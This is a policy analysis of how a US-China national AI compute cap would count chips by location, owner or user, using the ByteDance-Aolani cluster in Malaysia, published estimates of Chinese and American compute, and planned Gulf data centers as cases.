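# Counting offshore data centers and allied compute under national AI compute caps

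## What a national compute cap would count, and why borders do not settle it

A national compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the AI computing power attributed to one country. Compute here means the capacity of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The idea is usually discussed as part of a treaty between the United States and China, but no such cap is in force. Two governments that wanted one would have to agree on which chips count towards it before they could agree on a number. Location alone does not settle which chips count, because companies often own or rent chips in another country.

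In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, would use about 500 Nvidia server racks in Malaysia, each holding 72 B200 chips, for a total of about 36,000. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the report, Aolani Cloud would formally own and operate the machines, worth around $2.5 billion. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* describes Aolani as Singapore-based and adds that US export controls cover the B200 because Nvidia designed it in California. The site is Malaysian, the chip owner Singaporean, the tenant Chinese and the chip design American, so it is unclear whose cap the chips would fall under.

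In March this was a plan, and a large one for a company that then ran about $100 million of hardware, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Washington has since tightened its rules on remote access to such chips, which may stop similar deals. Any cap would still have to deal with the foreign-owned and foreign-rented clusters already running.

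### The units

A national compute cap limits how much AI compute a country has. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* defines that total as the country's stock of AI processors, each weighted by its effectiveness. Weighting is necessary because chips differ so much in speed that a plain count would be a poor measure of compute.

The common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses any chip as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, fix it at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Their paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. It also gives the conversion to total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export controls:

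TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, so for the H100 the first two terms come to 989, and 989 × 16 gives 15,824 TPP. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers keeps the same TPP, so the measure is hard to inflate that way. Both units measure peak speed and leave out memory. Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters for training but judge it less important than operations per second.

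Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes an operating data center in the Malaysian state of Johor with an estimated 584,000 H100e, or about 9.2 billion TPP. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, based this estimate on satellite and drone images, the cooling equipment, company disclosures and chip availability. It lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

A compute cap limits a stock of chips, unlike an export quota, which limits a flow across one border. In January 2026 the US government began allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, up to a volume limit. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated the limit at 850,000 H200s, half the number it assumed US customers had bought. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia uses none of that quota. The treaty's attribution rules would determine whether those chips count toward a Chinese compute cap.

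### Who can do what to a data center

A single cluster can involve at least seven roles, and the powers that come with them differ. One company may fill several of these roles, as Aolani does in the ByteDance plan.

| Party | Switch it off | Seize the chips | Inspect | Train a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state (Malaysia) | Yes, by order or by cutting the power | Yes | Yes | Only with the operator's help, or after seizure |
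| Building owner | Yes, by cutting power and cooling | No, though it can lock the doors | The premises, not the workloads | No |
| Chip owner (Aolani) | Yes | Can remove or sell its own property | Yes | Yes, on capacity it has not leased out |
| Cloud operator (Aolani) | Yes, customer by customer | No | Usage records, and more if it chooses to look | Yes, on idle capacity |
| Tenant (ByteDance) | Its own jobs only | No | Its own jobs only | Yes |
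| Ultimate parent of any of these companies | By instructing its subsidiary | By instructing its subsidiary | By instructing its subsidiary | By instructing its subsidiary |
| State that licensed the chips (United States) | Not directly; it can withhold further chips | No | Only if the host or the license terms allow it | No |

The list of parties involved can grow. In September 2026 Aolani (2026) announced a collaboration with Nvidia that includes a revenue-sharing and credit-support arrangement and would place 22,000 more processors in Malaysia and the Philippines. Whoever backs the credit may acquire a claim on the machines if the borrower fails. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reported that the company signed letters of intent a month later for 500 megawatts of Malaysian data center capacity. Aolani is to provide and run the chips once the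 facilities are complete, so they could have a separate landlord.

The table shows that the power to train a model and the power to take the hardware away can belong to different parties. ByteDance could train on the cluster every day and still lose it overnight if the Malaysian government decided to take it. Malaysia could seize the 36,000 processors and have no team ready to use them. Negotiators could therefore reasonably favor different treaties, focusing on the tenant if they worry about what China can train this year and on the host state if they worry about who would hold the chips in a crisis.

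### Territory and nationality

Treaties usually assign duties with a phrase such as "under its jurisdiction", which has at least two meanings for a data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two legal bases. Under the territorial principle, a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may claim jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. The United States and China have both applied the nationality principle in laws that compel their companies to answer official demands for data wherever the companies store it.

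Several countries have claims over the Malaysian cluster, and none of these claims cancels the others. Malaysia's is based on territory, while Singapore's and China's are based on nationality, through Aolani and ByteDance respectively. The United States might also have a claim, beyond its export controls. The Decoder notes that ByteDance has AI teams in San Jose and Seattle. If engineers there ran a training job on the Malaysian chips, they would be acting on American soil.

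A government's legal claim over a data center does not guarantee control of it. Richardson and colleagues stress that actual control depends on the government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The legal categories therefore do not fully match the table of powers.

The two principles give very different totals. Richardson and colleagues collected public records of 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value. Chinese companies operated 8% by number and 5% by value, which the researchers think is probably too low because projects in China are poorly documented. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, the sample mixes planned and existing projects, investment is only a proxy for computing power, and projects with no identifiable operator make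 up 36% of the value. Even so, if a treaty left "jurisdiction" undefined, something like half of the investment in this sample could be counted under a different country depending on who interpreted the treaty.

### Three rules, and the formulas that wait on them

An attribution rule determines which country's cap a chip counts against. A location rule counts the chip against the country where it is located. An ownership rule counts it against the home country of the company that owns it, usually that of the ultimate parent company. A user rule counts it against the home country of whoever uses its computing power.

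Under a treaty between only the United States and China, a location rule would assign the ByteDance cluster to Malaysia, which has no cap. If Aolani's ultimate parent is Singaporean, as Aolani is, an ownership rule would assign the cluster to Singapore, which has no cap either. Under either rule, 36,000 advanced chips used by a Chinese company would count toward no country's cap. Only a user rule would count them toward China's cap.

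The two sides have to agree on which chips count before they negotiate the size of the cap, whichever formula they prefer. They could freeze each country at its present level, much as the SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet strategic missile launchers, but nobody can add up a baseline without knowing which chips belong in it. They could set equal ceilings, as the START treaty of 1991 did with 6,000 deployed warheads a side, but then each government has to know how much of its allowance it has already used. Or they could fix a ratio, as the Washington Treaty of 1922 did for capital ships. AI Frontiers puts the present American lead over China at roughly 10 to 1. To write that ratio into a treaty, the drafters would have to decide whether ByteDance's rented chips count as Chinese and whether American-owned chips abroad count as American.

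### How one published draft assigns the chips

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the total arithmetic a run uses) and gather every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. They do not propose national caps, but someone must still be responsible for each cluster, so their text needs an attribution rule. It also shows how easily drafters can leave such a rule incomplete.

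Article I requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that the two words have different meanings. Article IV requires each party to stop prohibited training by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Under Article V, each party must ensure that all large clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities. Article II defines twenty terms, from "AI chips" to "Strict Threshold", but does not define "jurisdiction".

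The draft treaty's operative clauses tend to base obligations on where clusters are located. Each party must file a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days, giving location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers where available and interconnects. The register need not name owners or users. When the treaty's council calls a challenge inspection, the host state must grant access within 24 hours. A state that withdraws must remove the large clusters from its territory or render them inoperable. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model their inspections, covers sites on a state's territory and "any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that state. The draft's inspection article has no equivalent wording.

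The draft's notes on restricted research address remote use with the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third. The draft holds every state involved responsible for its own part. This works for a prohibition, because having three governments with a duty to stop the same forbidden project does no harm and may help. But a cap requires each chip to be assigned to exactly one state, or divided among states by an agreed rule. Otherwise, three states could each count the same 36,000 chips, for a total of 108,000, or each could assume that another had counted them, for a total of zero.

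The vagueness also matters less for Scher and colleagues because they want nearly every country to join. Malaysia would then be a party with its own register, which would include the ByteDance cluster. Customers from non-member countries could still rent chips in member countries under monitoring, although they mention a ban on such rentals as a possible further step. If only Washington and Beijing agreed to a cap, there would be no Malaysian register to record the cluster.

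### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI incidents and risks rather than limits, and their short history of talks is not very encouraging for anyone who hopes for limits. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the paper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. In Peru that November, the two sides did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

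The summit in Washington in September 2026 produced a regular dialogue, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would trigger it or what each side would disclose. In that week's trade talks, the American side ruled out negotiating over export controls that it regards as national security matters, according to the US trade representative, quoted in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Those controls are the main existing rules that sort chips by nationality. By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the two countries also expect to compare methods for testing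 advanced models before release, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. None of these reports mentions a limit on compute. That day Trump also told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026).

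Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's modest results might be close to the most the US-China relationship can support for now, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The US and Chinese presidents expect to meet next in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

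## Taking the inventory by place, owner and user

Negotiators who wanted to move from incident warnings to compute limits would need an inventory. Its natural form is a register that lists each cluster with three country labels, one each for place, owner and user. Adding up the compute by each label in turn gives three national tables, which have the same world total but divide it differently among countries.

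ByteDance's plan in Malaysia would be one row in the inventory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts each B200 chip as 2.5 H100e, so the plan's 36,000 chips come to about 90,000 H100e. The table by place would credit them to Malaysia, the table by owner to Singapore, and the table by user to China.

### How central banks keep two ledgers

Banking authorities have worked this way for decades. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, publishes two sets of statistics on international lending. The locational statistics assign a loan to the country of the office that books it. The consolidated statistics combine a banking group's worldwide business and assign it to the country of its headquarters. If the London branch of a Japanese bank lends to a Brazilian company, the loan appears under Britain in the locational statistics and under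 Japan in the consolidated ones. Economists use the locational figures to trace money across borders, and the consolidated figures to work out which countries' banks would bear the losses if Brazilian borrowers stopped paying.

A compute register could borrow a good deal from the BIS banking statistics. Analysts do not add the locational figures to the consolidated ones, because the same loan might be counted twice. The BIS also breaks the locational figures down by the nationality of the parent bank, which shows how much of London's lending belongs to Japanese groups. One version of the consolidated statistics classifies debt by its guarantor instead of the immediate borrower. A treaty would face much the same problem with a cluster rented through a reseller, where the direct customer is not the final user.

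National authorities collect the BIS figures from the banks themselves, but no such system exists for AI chips. Researchers therefore piece together the published totals from company accounts, customs records and press reports.

### The world total, and the table by place

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025 total roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The estimate covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a total of 17.1 million H100e, growing 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the total would grow from 17.1 million to 20 million in less than two months, so a different cut-off date could explain the gap.

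Customs records are one way to divide the total by place. In October 2026 Epoch AI combined them with estimates of China's own production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else, including the Gulf states and Southeast Asia. The American share is rising. It was between 60% and 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures.

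These figures run to June 2026, but the best estimates of ownership stop at the end of 2025. Epoch's finding that the world's stock tripled during 2025 lets us compare them, because it means about two-thirds of the year-end stock was new. Weighting the yearly shares accordingly gives the United States about 69% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, or 14 million H100e.

Smugglers try to keep their chips out of customs records, and two countries' records of the same trade can disagree. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch says the gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. A negotiator who relied only on Malaysia's records would count those chips in Malaysia instead of China.

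Researchers can also count clusters one at a time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this and found that about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15% was in China. Such a dataset includes only clusters that someone has reported or spotted. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used cluster data from Epoch, told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

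### The table by owner

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips from the sellers' financial disclosures. Nvidia discloses that about half of its data center revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Epoch divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. The biggest buyers seem to pay 5 to 10% less than others, so Epoch raises their chip counts by 3 to 6%. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those two companies and all of Huawei's to Chinese customers.

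Epoch AI reports that, by this method, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Adding xAI, with about 0.55 million, and the cloud company CoreWeave, with about 0.85 million, brings the American share to 78%, or 15.6 million H100e. The true share is higher because Epoch puts Tesla, the US national laboratories and many smaller cloud companies in a mixed "Other" category.

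American companies therefore own at least 1.5 million H100e more than the United States hosts. Most of the gap is probably American-owned hardware abroad, though the two estimates use different methods and some of the gap may be error. The gap is larger than Epoch's estimate for all Chinese companies together, which Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes as 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips and anything Chinese companies rent abroad.

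A treaty could not adopt Epoch AI's way of assigning ownership as it stands. Epoch attributes chips without legal or financial criteria, and credits a technology company with hardware that outside investors may partly own. This is reasonable for tracking an industry, but a government close to its cap would contest how every joint venture's chips were counted.

### The table by user

The table by user is mostly blank. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) 0.6 million. The ranges around these estimates are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five used 6.1 million, less than a third of all chips sold, and nobody has published a list of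 who uses the rest.

It can also be unclear who counts as a user. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, the chips could be counted under either company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that this choice changes a developer's total by 10 to 25%. It would not affect the count under a national cap, since both companies are American. Most of OpenAI's renting doesn't affect that count either, because its main suppliers are also American. The user table matters when the chips' owner and user come from different countries, and China is the largest known case.

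### China's total, channel by channel

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could have obtained by any route. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria distinguished four routes.

| Channel | H100e (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
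| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Nearly half of that total comes from the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export limits. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each counts as only 0.15 of an H100.

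For smuggled chips, Zakaria took the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 and ran a simulation for 2025 that gave another 312,000 H100e. The simulation draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, many thousands of times, to produce a spread of results. A single news story can change the estimate substantially. The 2025 figure was 240,000 before US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

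Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e made in China. The rest comes from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller designers. ChinaTalk takes its Nvidia, AMD and Huawei figures largely from Epoch, and those three makers total 1.16 million H100e, the same as Epoch's total for Chinese owners, so neither count independently confirms the other. ChinaTalk's total is higher because it adds the smaller Chinese designers and smuggled chips.

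Zakaria ran another simulation for remote access. He entered a range for each known project, most of them in Southeast Asia, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals.

The three channels inside China come to 1.82 million H100e, so counting remote access raises China's figure by about 56%. The increase ranges from 33% to 99% across ChinaTalk's range for remote access. It also depends on what is counted inside China, and the same rented compute would be an increase of 88% over Epoch's 1.16 million.

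ChinaTalk's remote category also combines clusters that Chinese companies built abroad with capacity that they rent from foreigners. A treaty would have to separate the two. If a Chinese company owns the chips in its Malaysian data center, an ownership rule already counts them as Chinese. The estimate does not show how much of the 1.03 million belongs to each group.

Put side by side, in rounded figures for the end of 2025, the three tables look like this.

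| H100e | By place | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 million | At least 15.6 million | Unknown; five developers use 6.1 million |
| China | 1.8 million | 1.8 million, plus Chinese-owned clusters abroad | 2.8 million |
| Everyone else | 4 million | Under 3 million | Unknown |

The American lead over China in compute is about 8 to 1 by place and 9 to 1 by owner. The lead by owner grows to 13 to 1 with Epoch's Chinese total, which leaves out smuggled chips and chips from the smaller Chinese designers. By user, the lead may be nearer 5 to 1, if we crudely assume that Americans use all the American-owned compute that Chinese companies do not rent. A treaty that fixed a ratio could therefore start from 5 to 1 or 13 to 1, depending on which chips it counted and whether it assigned them to owners or users.

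### A check from the demand side

ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino worked separately from Zakaria and counted workloads instead of chips. ChinaTalk gives his steps:

- Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other everyday uses keep about 237,000 H100e running around the clock.
- Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e.
- Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip is available for some 2,336 hours of that, which implies another 128,000 H100e and a minimum of about 558,000 in all.
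- Only about 20% of China's whole fleet is at work at any moment, because the rest is in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The match with the supply-side total is striking, but I would not lean on it.

The total depends heavily on the 20% figure, which Corvino took from conversations and common estimates. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The last step also seems to adjust for idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 he divides by it already includes idle chips. Dividing only the chips in use, at most 365,000, gives about 1.8 million, which happens to match Zakaria's count without any remote access. Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

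### Why estimates of rented compute run from 0.67 to 9 million

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set bounds on the rented part alone. Her lower bound of 670,000 H100e is the sum of the rentals that journalists and company reports have revealed. For her upper bound, she starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracts the chips sold to Chinese buyers and to companies that rent nothing out, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting through Epoch's "Other" category lowers the bound to 9 million.

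King attributes the 16 million to US-headquartered cloud providers, but her breakdown includes the whole "Other" category. Epoch describes that category as including foreign cloud companies and government-backed projects in countries such as France and Singapore, so some of the 16 million is not American.

The upper bound is so high because it measures what cloud companies could rent out, whoever the customer is. China could be using 9 million H100e only if its companies had rented nearly everything on the market. King thinks the real figure is probably near 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

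In a newer estimate, reported in iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected remote access to supply about 24% of China's total compute by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027. Those shares would add 32% and 45% to the compute China has at home. On the same basis, ChinaTalk's 56% increase is a 36% share of the total. The institute's lower share for 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese companies rent less, since their stock at home is also growing.

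The evidence on smuggling is better than the evidence on remote access, even though ChinaTalk gives smuggling the wider range. The top of its smuggling range is seven times the bottom, compared with three times for remote access. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made two estimates of smuggling, one of 530,000 H100e based on chips that went missing on the way to buyers and one of 700,000 based on the black market inside China. Its combined estimate was 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the quantities came from court cases.

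Rented compute can't be checked in the same way. Renting was generally legal in the period these estimates cover, so it produced few court cases, and no chip crosses a border when a customer logs in. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. The allowance for undiscovered rentals is therefore largely a guess. Rental contracts also end, so even a correct figure could go out of date within months.

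### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch and ChinaTalk convert chips to H100e by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit numbers. This choice can make a large difference when converting another government's figures. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the speech meant 16-bit operations, or half that if it meant 8-bit operations.

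The H100e unit leaves out memory, which can matter a great deal for a chip like the H20. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models for users. If a treaty counted each H20 as one H100 for that reason, China's legal imports would rise from 0.46 million to 1.7 million H100e. The unit also leaves out networking, so an H800 counts as a full H100 even though Nvidia slowed its links to other chips to satisfy export rules. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index that includes memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by that index, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit operations.

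National shares also depend on the unit of measurement. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's compute in H100e, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at around 11% when it measures Epoch's ownership data in gigawatts of power. Chinese chips deliver less computing per watt, so China's share would look about twice as large under a cap on electricity.

ChinaTalk does not deduct burned-out processors from its count. Smuggled ones may become permanently unusable sooner because Nvidia will not service them. A government counting its own stock would want to deduct failed chips, and its rival would want proof that they no longer worked.

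Chips not yet installed make a bigger difference. Epoch estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running at that date if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six (the match between the first figure and King's 16 million is a coincidence). Counting chips on delivery rather than once they are running therefore adds 4 to 8 million H100e to the world total, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the compute China owns, smuggles and rents.

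## Counting by location, and the US-owned clusters in the Gulf

A location rule counts each chip in the country where it stands. It produces the table by place, with about 14 million H100e for the United States and 1.8 million for China at the end of 2025. It is the simplest of the three rules to write because a chip can only be in one place, so two countries should never both count it. The drafters would still have to settle where a country's territory ends, when a chip starts and stops counting, and what happens to chips in countries without a cap.

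### What counts as territory

Nearly all AI chips are on land, where borders are seldom in doubt. A treaty would normally also count chips in a country's territorial sea, which can extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A ship beyond that limit falls mainly under the law of the country whose flag it flies, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves a satellite under the jurisdiction of the country that registered it. The drafters would therefore have to use registration to assign data centers on the high seas or in orbit to a country. Shipowners can choose their flag, so a ban on large clusters on the high seas might be safer.

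A military base that hosts foreign troops remains the host country's territory. If the US Air Force installed a cluster at Al Dhafra, the Emirati base where American troops are stationed, a pure location rule would count the chips as Emirati even if no Emirati official could use them. Most drafters would probably want an exception for chips that a government keeps on military bases abroad.

China's borders are harder to define. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China and name Macau separately, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and a treaty could list both. But China also claims Taiwan and would be unlikely to sign a treaty that named it as a country, and the United States would be unlikely to accept counting Taiwanese data centers as Chinese. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a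 "separate customs territory". A compute treaty could use the same phrase, which would also fit the customs records that much of the count depends on.

### When a chip starts and stops counting

The count could start when a chip enters the country, when a data center installs it, or when someone first switches it on. The choice matters because 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running. If only running chips counted, a government could stockpile chips in a warehouse and install them in the week it left the treaty. The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia dealt with the same problem for missiles by covering each new one from when it first left the factory. The equivalent for chips would be to start counting when a domestically made chip leaves the factory or an imported one clears customs.

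A chip would stop counting toward a country's cap when inspectors had verified its destruction, or when it left the country. Departures are easier to fake, as the billion-dollar gaps between Malaysian and Chinese trade records suggest. A treaty could keep counting an exported chip toward the sender's cap until the receiving country confirmed its arrival, so that chips in transit were also counted. But a country outside the treaty would have no duty to confirm arrivals.

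### Why negotiators would like the rule

Large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI could estimate the size of the DayOne site in Johor without knowing who owned the chips, and a location rule would need only that estimate. Power supply gives a second check. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), two Emirati utilities are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically to supply data centers. An inspector who knew how much electricity a site received could at least estimate the maximum number of chips running there.

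The rule also makes one government, the host, answerable for each site, and the host has the most direct powers over it. It can send in inspectors, cut off the electricity or seize the machines without a foreign parent company's cooperation. This is a strong reason to count chips where they are if a cap is meant to limit what a country could do with compute in a crisis, when contracts and foreign court orders may count for little.

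### Building abroad

The central weakness of counting by location is that a capped country can build somewhere else. Suppose the United States had a cap of 14 million H100e and had reached it. If American companies moved 1 million H100e to a country without a cap, the US count would fall to 13 million, and they could buy another million. They would then own 15 million while the United States still complied with the cap. They could train models on the chips abroad over a network, from the same offices.

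Climate negotiators know this problem well. Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change guidelines have each government count the greenhouse gases released on its territory and in offshore areas under its jurisdiction. If a factory moves from Britain to China, its emissions leave the British inventory, even if it still makes the same goods for British customers. Peters, Minx and colleagues (2011), in *Growth in emission transfers via international trade from 1990 to 2008*, estimated that in 2008 developing countries released 1.6 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide making goods for rich countries than rich countries released making goods for developing ones. This difference was larger than the emission cuts under the Kyoto Protocol, which set targets only for rich countries.

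The parallel is imperfect, and offshoring would probably be a worse problem for a compute cap than for carbon limits. Much of the shift in emissions came from manufacturing that moved for cheaper labor, not to escape a carbon limit. A compute cap would bind a handful of very large companies that choose sites years ahead and already build wherever they can get power. But the US government licenses many exports of advanced chips, so it could stop this kind of offshoring. No government had comparable control over where factories moved.

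Drafters could close the gap by restricting chip exports to countries without a cap, by bringing those countries into the treaty, or by counting chips there toward the cap of the owner's home country. The last option would turn the location rule into a mixed rule that also counts by ownership.

### What exists in the Gulf

The Gulf states are the largest test of the rule. The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is planned to have 5 gigawatts of data centers, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such deployment outside the United States. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. The Emirati company G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's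 brother, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Very little of this is running. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026, and an executive quoted in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* claimed that work never stopped during the war with Iran. El Colombiano described the 200 megawatts as almost finished, but in late October The National called the first phase's progress unclear. Later phases were still only planned.

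The war may also have changed the plan. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Reuters reported that month that Emirati officials were likely to replace most of the single campus with a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

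Dispersal would not change the count under a location rule, since every site would still be in the UAE, but it would make the count harder to check. Satellite images would show less of a cluster inside a mountain, although each new site would also need its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling.

Comparing these plans with the inventory requires converting gigawatts into a number of chips. An Nvidia rack with 72 B200-generation chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the plans come to the following.

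| Site | Power | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 200 MW | 250,000 |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | 1.25 million |
| Whole UAE campus | 5 GW | 6.25 million |

The whole campus would hold about 45% as much compute as the United States hosted at the end of 2025, and more than three times as much as China did. Later chips will do more work per watt, so the campus could hold more than this, but the American and Chinese totals will also have grown by the time it is complete.

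Current capacity is far smaller. All the data centers in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in The National, an average draw of about 340 megawatts. Even if they had all run only B200s, they would have held about 430,000 H100e, and most were surely doing ordinary computing. The choice of rule would therefore hardly change today's national totals, and would mainly affect how much the United States and its companies could add in the Gulf later.

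Microsoft has published unusually precise figures for its chips in the UAE. In November 2025 it reported having the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there and licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 is a little under a third of an H100, so the total is about 26,000 H100e, or a tenth of Stargate UAE's first stage.

The main builder in Saudi Arabia is Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain was going ahead with plans for more than 6 gigawatts and wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At Stargate UAE's price of about $30 billion for 1 gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for less than 100 megawatts, so a drafter should treat the 6 gigawatts as an ambition.

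### Who gets the chips, and on what terms

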